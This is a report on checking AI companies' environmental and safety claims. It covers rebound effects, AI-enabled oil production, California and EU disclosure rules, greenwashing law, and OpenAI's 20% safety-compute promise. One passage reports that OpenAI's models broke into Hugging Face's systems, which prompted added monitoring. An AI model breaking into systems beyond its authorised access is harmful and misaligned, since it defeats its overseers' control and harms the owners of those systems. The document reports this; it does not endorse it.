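When a tool makes something cheaper, people may do more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose better routes cut fuel use per kilometre by 10%, and drivers then travel 5% further. Their total fuel use falls by 5.5%, so the rebound cancels nearly half the saving. They would have to drive about 11% further to cancel all of it. Smoother traffic lights could have a similar effect by attracting cars from other roads or passengers from buses.

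Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) acknowledged that cutting emissions in one area can raise them in another, and that this is hard to control for. It also called estimates of this kind "inherently difficult, imprecise".

Rebound effects across the whole economy are even harder to estimate. If AI makes economies grow faster, they will use more energy for everything else. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes new modelling in which the extra growth raises energy demand, but less than proportionally. This is some evidence against the view that growth would cancel all the savings, but it is a modelled result and depends partly on governments' energy policies.

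Several companies can also claim the same tonne of avoided emissions. If a homeowner installs solar panels, the panel maker, the installer, the bank that lent the money and the company that mapped the roof could each report the full saving. Each might describe its role accurately, but together they would report four times the real cut. Google's total could also include double counting, because Google estimates each product's effect separately and adds them up. If a driver follows a suggested route through retimed traffic lights, some of the fuel saved could be counted twice.

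### AI for oil and gas producers

AI also enables emissions. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, argue that most debate overlooks environmentally harmful uses of AI, such as finding oil or targeting advertisements. They cite an industry estimate that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%, and a study which found that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022. Both figures cover more than AI.

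The IEA scenario with 1.4 billion tonnes of savings also includes an effect of this kind. In that scenario, AI lowers the full cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10%, according to *Digital Transformation*, an article in the oil and gas trade publication OGN News. The 1.4 billion tonnes covers sectors that use energy, such as transport and buildings, so it would not account for any extra oil and gas that cheaper drilling brings to market.

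ExxonMobil said in 2019 that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. By a rough calculation, if all of that were oil, burning it would emit about 7.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than a third of Microsoft's latest reported footprint.

Critics should examine this number and its baseline as carefully as they examine Google's. It comes from a forecast, and some of the extra barrels would replace oil that other producers would have sold. If they replaced four-fifths of it, the net effect would be about 1.6 million tonnes. A company that takes credit for the wind farms its software helped to plan should also count the wells its software helped to drill. Google has less to count here than some rivals, since it said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI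 for oil and gas extraction.

### The best-documented savings

Among Google's nine products, the strongest evidence is for contrail forecasting. Contrails, the lines of cloud behind aircraft, trap heat and cause about 35% of aviation's warming effect. Google's researchers put their forecasts into American Airlines' flight-planning software for a trial of 2,400 transatlantic flights. Vahdat and colleagues report that the flights that followed plans to avoid contrails formed them at a rate 62% lower than the control group. Not every flight followed its plan, so the reduction across all flights given a plan would be smaller.

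Google also published the emissions from the computing. The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes that the forecasting model emitted 380 tonnes and helped prevent warming equivalent to 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The benefit is small so far because few airlines use the forecasts. Converting contrail warming into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide adds uncertainty to the estimate.

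Studies in American and British homes also measured how much heating and cooling energy Nest thermostats saved, and Google applies the resulting percentages to Nest thermostats in other countries. The studies are good evidence for homes like those sampled, but weaker evidence for countries with different climates, buildings and habits.

The IEA estimates that better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning in larger buildings saves around 10% of the energy those systems use. For Green Light, Google compared vehicle movements from at least three weeks before and after each change to the traffic lights. This is better evidence than a model alone, but a school holiday or roadworks could also change the traffic between the two periods.

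In these examples, the evidence tends to get weaker as the claimed saving grows. The contrail trial had a control group and supports a saving of 3,000 tonnes. The claimed saving from routing is a thousand times as large, but Google's published method uses detailed records without a comparison group.

### What study would settle it

For a single product, the company could run a randomised trial. Google could hide the fuel-saving suggestion from a random 5% of drivers for a year and compare total fuel use per driver in the two groups. The comparison should include people who saw the suggestion and ignored it, because leaving them out would make the tool look more effective than it is. The trial would measure both the baseline, from the drivers who didn't see the suggestion, and the drivers' own rebound, because total fuel use includes any extra driving. Software companies routinely run trials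 like this to test small design changes.

With small changes, the same approach would work for other products. Google could offer its traffic-light advice to cities in a random order and measure the surrounding roads as well as the junctions. It could release a new version of its solar tool in randomly chosen counties first, then count the permits that local governments publish. An outside researcher should choose the measure of success in advance and receive the data whatever the result.

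No trial can cover AI as a whole, but researchers could roughly estimate its net effect on emissions. They would need figures for emissions from AI computing, including construction, separate from those for other computing. Joshi notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google do not disclose how much of their growth in energy demand comes from AI. Researchers would also have to draw a random sample of AI uses from sales or usage records, so that advertising and oil exploration had the same chance of selection as wind forecasting. They could then test the largest uses in the sample and estimate the effects of the rest. The result would have a wide margin of error, but it would not rely on examples picked by the companies selling the tools.

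Forecasts for 2035 are uncertain, but forecasters can make them easier to check. The IEA's scenario assumes that factories, drivers and building managers adopt certain tools at certain rates. If the IEA published the rates it assumes for 2028 and 2030, anyone could check whether adoption was on course years before the 2035 emissions figures were available.

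## What do reporting rules and consumer law require?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI developers to publish how much electricity or water their models use. A California law comes closest by making large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the first reports were due on 10 November 2026. The EU collects more detailed data from data centres but keeps each site's figures confidential. Consumer law lets a company stay silent, but courts and regulators can act if it makes a misleading claim.

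### California's emissions law

The Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023 (SB 253) covers companies formed under US law that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the test counts worldwide revenue and applies to both private and listed companies. Emissions outside California count too. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) estimates that the law covers about 2,500 companies.

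The state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), runs the programme. The law and CARB's draft rules set out three stages:

1. In 2026, companies report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions for the previous financial year.
2. From 2027, an independent reviewer must give limited assurance of those figures, and companies were also to start reporting Scope 3.
3. By 2030, the reviewer must give reasonable assurance.

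CARB plans to accept several assurance standards, including ISSA 5000 and the American standards that Ernst & Young used for Alphabet. The law caps penalties at $500,000 a year, which is trivial for companies as large as Alphabet.

The regulation took effect on 12 October (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026), so companies had less than a month between the final rules and the deadline. For the first year, CARB's guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), lets companies submit an existing report, choose their own emission factors and go without assurance. A company that was neither collecting emissions data in December 2024 nor planning to can send a letter saying so instead of figures. This favours companies that had avoided measuring their emissions, though only for one year.

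Anthropic may not have had to report in 2026. Under CARB's July 2026 draft regulation, a company's revenue is the lower of the totals for its two previous financial years. Anthropic has said that its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, and it was growing fast, so it must have earned less than that during 2024. If the final text kept the clause, Anthropic's first compulsory report is due in 2027. It may have filed anyway, since a spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell in August that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to comply. OpenAI's revenue was well over $1 billion in both 2024 and 2025.

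Outsiders should eventually be able to read the two companies' filings, but CARB's guidance gives no publication date. According to Jones Day's *CARB Opens SB 253 Reporting Intake* (2026), CARB tells companies that it will make uploaded reports and letters public, and its form doesn't let them mark anything as confidential. The law also requires a public website for the data, and CARB must commission an academic report on the filings by July 2027. Anyone could request a filing sooner under California's public records law, and CARB would have little reason to refuse, because it has told companies to leave out confidential information.

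### Why a developer that rents may report little

Suppose a developer uses 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, of which its offices and laboratories use 100,000 megawatt-hours and data centres use the rest. If all the grids involved emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the electricity causes 3.2 million tonnes of emissions. How much of this the developer reports in Scope 2 depends on who runs the servers.

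| How the developer gets its computing | Developer's Scope 2, location-based | Counted by its suppliers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all its own data centres | 3,200,000 tonnes | None |
| Runs half and rents half from cloud companies | 1,620,000 tonnes | 1,580,000 tonnes |
| Rents everything from cloud companies | 40,000 tonnes | 3,160,000 tonnes |

In the last row, the developer's report is accurate but covers only 1.25% of the emissions from its electricity use. If the developer also bought certificates for its offices, it could report a market-based total of zero. Someone who compared that report with Google's would conclude that the developer hardly pollutes.

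The other emissions may still reach California's records in the combined totals that Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX have to report. But CARB assesses revenue separately for each legal entity. If a data centre's owner has less than $1 billion in revenue, the site's emissions may not have to be reported unless a larger company controls the site.

Developers can partly choose which row they fall into. Under the GHG Protocol, a company normally counts the sources it controls. A developer that leases a whole building and runs its own servers there would usually count the electricity in Scope 2, while a developer that buys computing as a service would count it in Scope 3. Raimonde and Maxwell report that OpenAI and Anthropic could classify emissions from rented capacity as Scope 3, which would have delayed most of their reporting until 2027. A court has since put even the 2027 reporting in doubt.

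### The November 2026 ruling

On 9 November, the day before the deadline, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups to SB 253 and a second law, SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk. The groups argued that the laws violate the constitutional right to free speech by compelling companies to speak. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that opponents also said the laws would impose massive costs.

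A majority of the judges allowed California to require Scope 1 and 2 reports but found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the constitution. They treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech, which states can regulate fairly freely. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". Scope 3 emissions depend on the conduct of many other businesses, so the majority applied a much stricter test to that requirement. California failed the test because companies would have to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages, which the majority thought too inaccurate to justify the burden, and because the state had produced no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

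The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the whole law could be invalid, including the requirement to file the reports that companies have just submitted. Either side could also ask a larger group of the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, or ask the Supreme Court to review it.

The court's reasoning applies poorly to rented computing. The majority was worried about "diffuse third-party conduct", such as the emissions of thousands of suppliers. An AI developer may rent from fewer than ten companies, all of which have meters and bills, and the rented servers run the developer's own models. The judges suggested that the state could make its own estimates, but the state could not divide the emissions of a site like Colossus among its tenants without seeing the leases. A narrower law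 that covered only the electricity used by rented servers would be easier to defend, since it would concern the company's own operations. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that California's legislature could try again in 2027.

CARB's plans for Scope 3 had gaps before the ruling. It meant to require reporting on five of the GHG Protocol's fifteen categories: purchased goods and services, fuel and energy, waste, business travel and commuting. Capital goods were not on the list, so the cloud companies could have left out their new servers and buildings. Leased assets were not on it either, so a developer that classed its rented data centres as leased assets instead of a purchased service could have left them out.

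The court also rejected California's argument that the law prevents misleading speech. Morrison Foerster reports that the court saw no evidence that companies routinely mislead people when they discuss climate change. The judges also held that using green branding while lobbying against climate laws is not inherently misleading. General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign combined the two, so conduct that researchers call greenwashing may be legal.

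### What the EU collects

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, owners and operators must report every year on data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. For each site, they report total electricity use, the computing equipment's electricity use, water use, the waste heat it reuses, and how much renewable power it gets from certificates, contracts and its own generation. The European Commission uses the data to calculate efficiency measures, such as water used per unit of computing energy.

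The first reports were due in September 2024, and several hundred sites reported, far fewer than the number covered. The directive told governments to make the data public except for trade secrets, but the Commission's 2024 regulation setting up the database made all information about individual sites confidential. The public therefore sees only national and EU totals and averages. These figures can't show whether a particular data centre keeps its promises to a town. The reports also don't name the data centres' tenants, so even the officials who can read them could not work out how much electricity OpenAI uses in Europe.

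The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing power used. A voluntary code of practice, written to help developers comply, includes a form for recording training energy in megawatt-hours.

Developers give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities when asked. They don't have to publish it, and the separate information they must give to businesses that build on their models does not include energy use. Most developers of freely available models are exempt. The requirement also covers the model rather than the company's yearly operations, so it would not produce the total that outsiders need to check a per-prompt figure. Officials can, however, use the documentation to check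 a published training figure against the developer's own records.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report material emissions in all three scopes. In early 2026 the EU limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, and dropped a plan to raise the required assurance from limited to reasonable. The directive also covers non-EU companies that earn enough in the EU. Raimonde and Maxwell expect it to require full emissions reports from OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029. This could close the rental gap that the court has left open in California, although the EU has already delayed the directive once.

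### Federal retreat and voluntary schemes

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring large listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions that were material to investors. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule before any company had to comply. Under the Trump administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule and has moved to scrap it. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending emissions reporting for most of the industrial facilities that have reported since 2010. The reporting programme can cover a gas plant built beside a data centre, so ending it would remove one of the few federal records of the plant's emissions.

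OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Before the SEC's retreat, going public would have brought them closer to a federal duty to report emissions. Now their investors depend on general rules about disclosing material risks. Raimonde and Maxwell note that SpaceX left emissions out of its filing and that this didn't seem to hurt it with investors.

The United Nations launched an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in June 2026. The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked companies to measure and publish their carbon, water and land use and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. Companies can ignore the request without penalty. The renewable energy target is also vague unless the UN specifies how companies should match renewable energy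 to their electricity use, since the cloud companies already claim to use 100% renewable energy by their own methods.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Google and Mistral were among the ten even though both had published per-prompt figures that summer. The index mainly covers the energy, carbon and water involved in building a company's flagship model, which those figures leave out. The scores measure only what companies publish, so a developer could get full marks for disclosing its energy use while using a great deal of energy.

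### Does compulsory disclosure change conduct?

The best evidence on the effects of mandatory emissions disclosure comes from heavy industry. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared industrial sites owned by these companies with sites owned by other European companies. Emissions at the UK companies' sites fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant loss of profit margin.

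The sites already reported their emissions publicly under the EU's carbon market, so the UK rule revealed little that an outsider could not have found with effort. It mainly put a single total in a document that investors and directors read. This is encouraging for SB 253, which would do much the same. But the UK also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which makes comparisons with other countries harder to interpret.

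In the United States, Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the government began publishing their data. Yang and colleagues found a similar cut, 7%, at US power plants, although emissions rose at some small plants that did not have to report. Tomar's evidence suggests that managers used the figures to compare their plants with competitors'. If so, disclosure would have less effect when companies calculate their data in different ways.

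WilmerHale reports that the appeals court relied on studies showing cuts of about 7 to 8%. These three studies found cuts in that range, but they measured the fuel that industrial sites burned. An AI developer's operational emissions come mostly from electricity, so a reporting duty might lead it to buy more certificates without using less power.

An 8% effect would also be small compared with the industry's growth. For Microsoft it would be about 1.6 million tonnes, less than half of the increase in its emissions in its latest year. Microsoft already publishes its emissions, so a new reporting duty would probably reduce them by less than 8%. The effect could be larger for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their managers, customers and investors have had no published figures to compare with those of rivals.

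### When is a green claim illegal?

Consumer law can reach a company that publishes no data. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans statements and omissions that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision. A 2024 amendment, which has applied since 27 September 2026, adds practices that are always illegal. Verfassungsblog's *Contesting Big Tech’s AI Greenwashing* (2026) lists three that matter here:

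- generic claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" by a company that cannot show excellent environmental performance
- claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it
- claims that a product is carbon neutral or has a reduced impact because of offsets.

A claimant who proves one of these practices does not have to show that it affected consumers' decisions. The ban on offset claims covers products but not whole companies. An AI company that advertised a "carbon-neutral chatbot" on the basis of offsets would break the ban. A claim that the company itself is carbon neutral would still have to pass the general test for misleading claims.

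The amendment also requires a claim about future environmental performance to rest on clear public commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable, dated targets. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. If Google promoted its 2030 target to European consumers, it would need a separate expert report, because Ernst & Young's letter for Alphabet does not cover progress towards targets.

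#### What counts as consumer-facing

The directive covers only statements connected with selling or supplying something to consumers. It excludes investor communications and compulsory reports, and it is unclear how far it covers company blogs and sustainability policies. In October 2025, a Paris court ruled on a challenge by campaign groups to the oil company TotalEnergies' statements about its net-zero ambitions. It held that claims on a website that also gave consumers information about the company's products were linked closely enough to consumer sales, but that press statements and posts on its general social media accounts were not.

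If courts followed the same approach for AI companies, some of the claims discussed so far would probably fall as follows:

| Claim | Where the company made it | Would the directive probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A route in Google Maps is more fuel-efficient | Inside the product | Yes |
| OpenAI runs on 100% renewable energy | Staff replies to users | Probably |
| Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours per prompt | Research paper and company blog | Unclear |
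| Google's measures avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions | Annual environmental report | Probably not, unless Google repeats it in advertising |

The Paris court found that TotalEnergies misled consumers by claiming to pursue net zero while developing new oil and gas fields. Verfassungsblog argues that cloud companies are open to a similar challenge because their emissions are rising. This is plausible but would be harder to prove, because the court could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has found new fields incompatible with the Paris climate targets. No equally authoritative source has found this of new data centres, and a cloud company could answer that its emissions will fall once the clean power it has contracted comes online. A challenge to a specific omission would be easier to win. If an advertisement mentions wind farms but not that the company's emissions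 have risen by half, the claimant needs only the company's annual report to prove the increase.

A Dutch case shows that a claim can be illegal without being false. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that 15 of 19 environmental statements by the airline KLM were misleading, some because they were vague or presented measures such as tree planting and alternative fuels too favorably. By this standard, "AI is good for the planet" is riskier for a company than a statement that names one tool and gives its measured saving.

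#### US tools

US federal law bans deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides explain how the agency applies that ban to environmental claims. The guides date from 2012 and are not binding. They advise companies not to claim without qualification that a service uses renewable energy if fossil fuels power any part of it, unless the company has matched that power with renewable energy certificates. This exception covers most cloud companies' "100% renewable" claims because the certificates need not come from new plants or the same grid.

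States can go further. Since 2024, California has required companies that make net-zero or carbon-neutral claims there to publish how they determined that a claim is accurate and how they measure progress. New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS over its promise to reach net zero by 2040, arguing that the company had no workable plan. In a 2025 settlement, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero as a goal instead of a pledge. The cloud companies have recently started calling their goals "moonshots" and "big bets", which would reduce their risk in a case like this.

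Investor law covers much of what consumer law leaves out. The SEC's action against the two investment advisers over false AI claims relied on rules against misleading clients and investors. Once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, investors who lose money because of a false statement in the companies' filings can sue. These rules don't protect residents near a data centre whose owner misstated its water use.

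#### Modest remedies

Successful cases have changed what companies tell the public more than how they operate. The Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to remove the misleading statements and awarded the campaign groups €8,000 each. The Amsterdam court did not order KLM to publish a correction, because the airline had already stopped using the statements. Regulators have more power than campaign groups. When authorities in several EU countries act together against a widespread breach, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

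Bad publicity may cost companies more than the damages do. But a company can avoid that risk by greenhushing, or keeping quiet about its environmental record, and consumer law gives it no reason to publish anything. If a developer has never reported its electricity use, a lawsuit over a slogan could lead it to drop the slogan and keep its records private. Consumer law works better alongside a duty to report, because the company then can't withdraw the figures that contradict its advertising.

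### The figures that would make claims comparable

Each existing rule collects part of what is needed. SB 253 requires emissions totals but not electricity or water use, and Marketplace quotes the energy researcher Eric Masanet as saying that technology companies' reports have no separate line for AI. The EU has electricity and water data for each site, but the data doesn't identify tenants. A minimum set of disclosures would combine company totals with site data, using the same definitions for every company.

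| Yearly figure for each large data centre | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Owner, operator, and the share of computing used by each tenant with more than a tenth | Which developer is responsible |
| Electricity used in total and by computing equipment, and highest demand in megawatts | Efficiency claims and claims about a site's size |
| Fuel burned and electricity generated on site | Pollution from gas turbines |
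| Water withdrawn and consumed, by source | Promises to local communities |

| Yearly figure for each company | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Electricity used at sites it runs and at sites it rents | Whether its reported emissions cover most of its computing |
| Electricity used for training and research, for answering prompts, and for other services | Energy figures per prompt |
| Scope 2 emissions by both methods, and certificates by region and age of plant | "100% renewable" |
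| Scope 3 emissions, with rented computing and capital goods on separate lines | Net-zero targets |
| Water consumed on site and at power plants, with replenishment reported separately | "Water positive" targets |
| Level of assurance for each figure, and any changes to earlier years | How far to trust the rest |

The tenant shares would provide a second record for checking each developer's claims. Suppose a site uses 1 million megawatt-hours and its owner reports that one developer used 60% of the computing. The developer's own total for electricity used at rented sites should then include about 600,000 megawatt-hours from this site. If that total is only 400,000, one of the two companies has made a mistake or used a different definition, and a regulator can ask them to explain the difference.

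Companies would object that these figures reveal their costs and plans to competitors. The objection is strongest for tenant shares and the split between training and prompts, so companies could report those to a regulator immediately and publish them a year later. It is weak for the site figures, since Alphabet and Meta already publish some of them by location. Smaller operators might struggle with the paperwork, but a threshold of, say, 50 megawatts would exempt them and still cover the sites where developers train their largest models. In Europe, operators already submit most of the site figures every year, so the Commission could publish those for the largest sites without requiring new measurements.

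## Can compute and spending show whether promises about safety and the public good are kept?

Records of emissions, electricity and water do not show how a developer divides its computing power between safety research and everything else. If a developer promises a particular split, the public has to trust its internal accounts. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, and nobody outside the company can yet say whether OpenAI is keeping it.

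### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers call this problem alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the company's promise of compute in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it adds "over the next four years", assigns the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expects many teams to contribute.

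Neither version defines the total. "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was using that day, or also the capacity it had ordered for later years. The four years could be when OpenAI would use the compute or when it would receive it, and the South China Morning Post reported the promise as a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year.

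These readings are far apart. OpenAI's finance chief has put its compute at 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 and about 1.9 for 2025. Suppose that the company had secured 200 megawatts by July 2023:

| Reading of the promise | Alignment compute in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time | 380 megawatts | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute in every year | 40 megawatts | 2.1% |
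| 5% of the July 2023 compute in every year | 10 megawatts | 0.5% |
| 2% of the July 2023 compute for three years, then 14% | 4 megawatts | 0.2% |

Someone who hears "20% of its compute" would most naturally take the first reading, but it does not fit the words "secured to date". OpenAI's compute grew so fast that the company could keep the promise in the second row with about 2% of what it had two years later. If "secured" included large orders for future capacity, the last three figures would all be higher.

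Kahn's sources, six people familiar with the team's work, said the team never received close to 20% under any interpretation of that figure. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

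The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. The refusals also count against a possible defence, that 25 people could not have used so much compute. The main limit of this evidence is that it covers one team for less than 11 months of a four-year promise.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but that summer it replied to a group of US senators who had asked whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what share of its compute would go to safety. The Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published the senators' letter. OpenAI said the 20% was for AI safety over a "multi-year period" and had always been meant for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". It said it continued to uphold the commitment, but gave no figure for the compute it had provided. Altman made the same point in a social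 media post that NDTV reproduced, but promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" without mentioning the 2023 limit. Read literally, his version matches the first row of the table.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20%, as the reply to the senators seems to allow, would make the promise much easier to keep. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the back-loaded version of the promise, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

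Developers have published very little about safety compute since then. In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of 20%, which is easy to confuse with its 2023 promise on alignment research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company began to monitor its riskiest work more closely after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, it would add 2% to the total. Monitoring is also a safeguard for present models, so it would not count towards the promised alignment research.

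OpenAI also paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this could cost more than a research budget, yet it would not appear in any figure for safety compute. It might not appear in electricity records either, because the same chips can do other work during the pause.

### What a meter can add

Suppose a data centre can draw 100 megawatts and uses 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches its computing equipment. The equipment then gets at most 83.3 megawatts. If each accelerator (the chip that does most AI computing) needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, the site can run about 59,500 accelerators and supply at most 521 million accelerator-hours a year. A developer that claimed to have used 600 million hours there for safety research that year would be wrong, whatever its internal records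 showed.

Within that limit, the meter doesn't show what the computing is for. A fifth of the site would be 11,900 accelerators, and they would draw the same power whether they were testing ways to control a future AI or training the next product. A detailed power trace might distinguish a large training run, in which thousands of chips speed up and pause together, from chatbot traffic that rises and falls with the working day, but it could not distinguish a training run for alignment research from one for a new chatbot. Satellite estimates of a site's power are less precise than meter readings and have the same limitation.

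The records that show what compute was used for are internal to the company. Data centres use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and its logs can show which team ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. OpenAI's quarterly budgets suggest it already tracked compute by team. Electricity meter readings are useful for checking that such logs are complete.

For example, a site's electricity bill shows an average draw of 84 megawatts, enough to run 50,000 accelerators at full power. The developer's logs show only 40,000 in use, 4,000 of them for safety research, and it reports a safety share of 10%. The logs therefore leave a fifth of the power unexplained. If it ran another 10,000 accelerators that were training products, the true share was 8%. But another customer might have been using those accelerators, or the machines might have used more power than the calculation assumes,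 so the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. For rented servers, the cloud supplier's invoices would probably be a better check than electricity bills, because suppliers usually bill for chips and hours.

It is harder to check whether work is for safety than to check the hours spent on it. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful advice and more pleasant to use, so a developer could call the same job safety work or product work. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a model's general ability and the compute used to train it. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

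### A promise that an auditor could test

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity in 2023 with a longer promise. This version assumes, for illustration, that the company was then using 50,000 accelerators:

> By 5 July 2027 we will use at least 350 million accelerator-hours for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. This is 20% of what the 50,000 accelerators we use today could supply in four years. We will use at least 70 million of these hours each year, and will convert hours on newer chips into equivalent hours on today's chips. Neither safety work on current products nor training models for release will count. We will label each qualifying job when it starts. An outside reviewer, whom we cannot dismiss before 2028, will compare our logs with our suppliers' invoices and inspect a random sample of labelled jobs. Each year the reviewer will publish the hours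 used and the number of requests for alignment compute that we refused.

The yearly minimum equals about 8,000 accelerators running all year. It prevents the company from leaving nearly everything to the last year, when a change of plan or management could cancel it. The conversion matters because a chip bought in 2026 does far more computing per hour than one bought in 2023. Labelling jobs at the start makes it harder to reclassify product work when a deadline approaches, although the reviewer would still need to understand the research well enough to spot a misleading label. Publishing the number of refused requests would have exposed the pattern that Kahn's sources described.

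Even this version measures only effort. A company could meet the target by running large, useless experiments, or miss it because its researchers found more efficient methods. A shortfall would show that OpenAI had broken its promise, but not that its models were unsafe.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Most safety promises do not include a number. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and researching AI's risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. A company got a point only if its own documents,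 published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 of 30 points). The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The weakest area was the security of model weights, which had three indicators. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies earned no points.

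A zero does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to protect weights hardly applies to them. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, which left some companies with little to do.

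A high score is also limited evidence. One indicator is whether a company "advances AI safety research". A developer that gave its safety team a twentieth of the compute it had promised could still publish good papers and earn the point. The researchers excluded news reports and leaks, which made the comparison fairer but meant that Kahn's reporting could not affect OpenAI's score. The ranking therefore shows which companies documented their safety work best, which favors large companies with communications staff.

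Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, suit each company's role in the industry, and give the public a way to check them. They suggest, for example, that companies report what they have done within six months of making a commitment. They also want companies to say what they changed because of the commitment, since a promise to continue existing work may look like progress without changing anything.

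### How much can an auditor confirm?

A company that cannot publish its security arrangements or compute budgets could show them to an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for such audits. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

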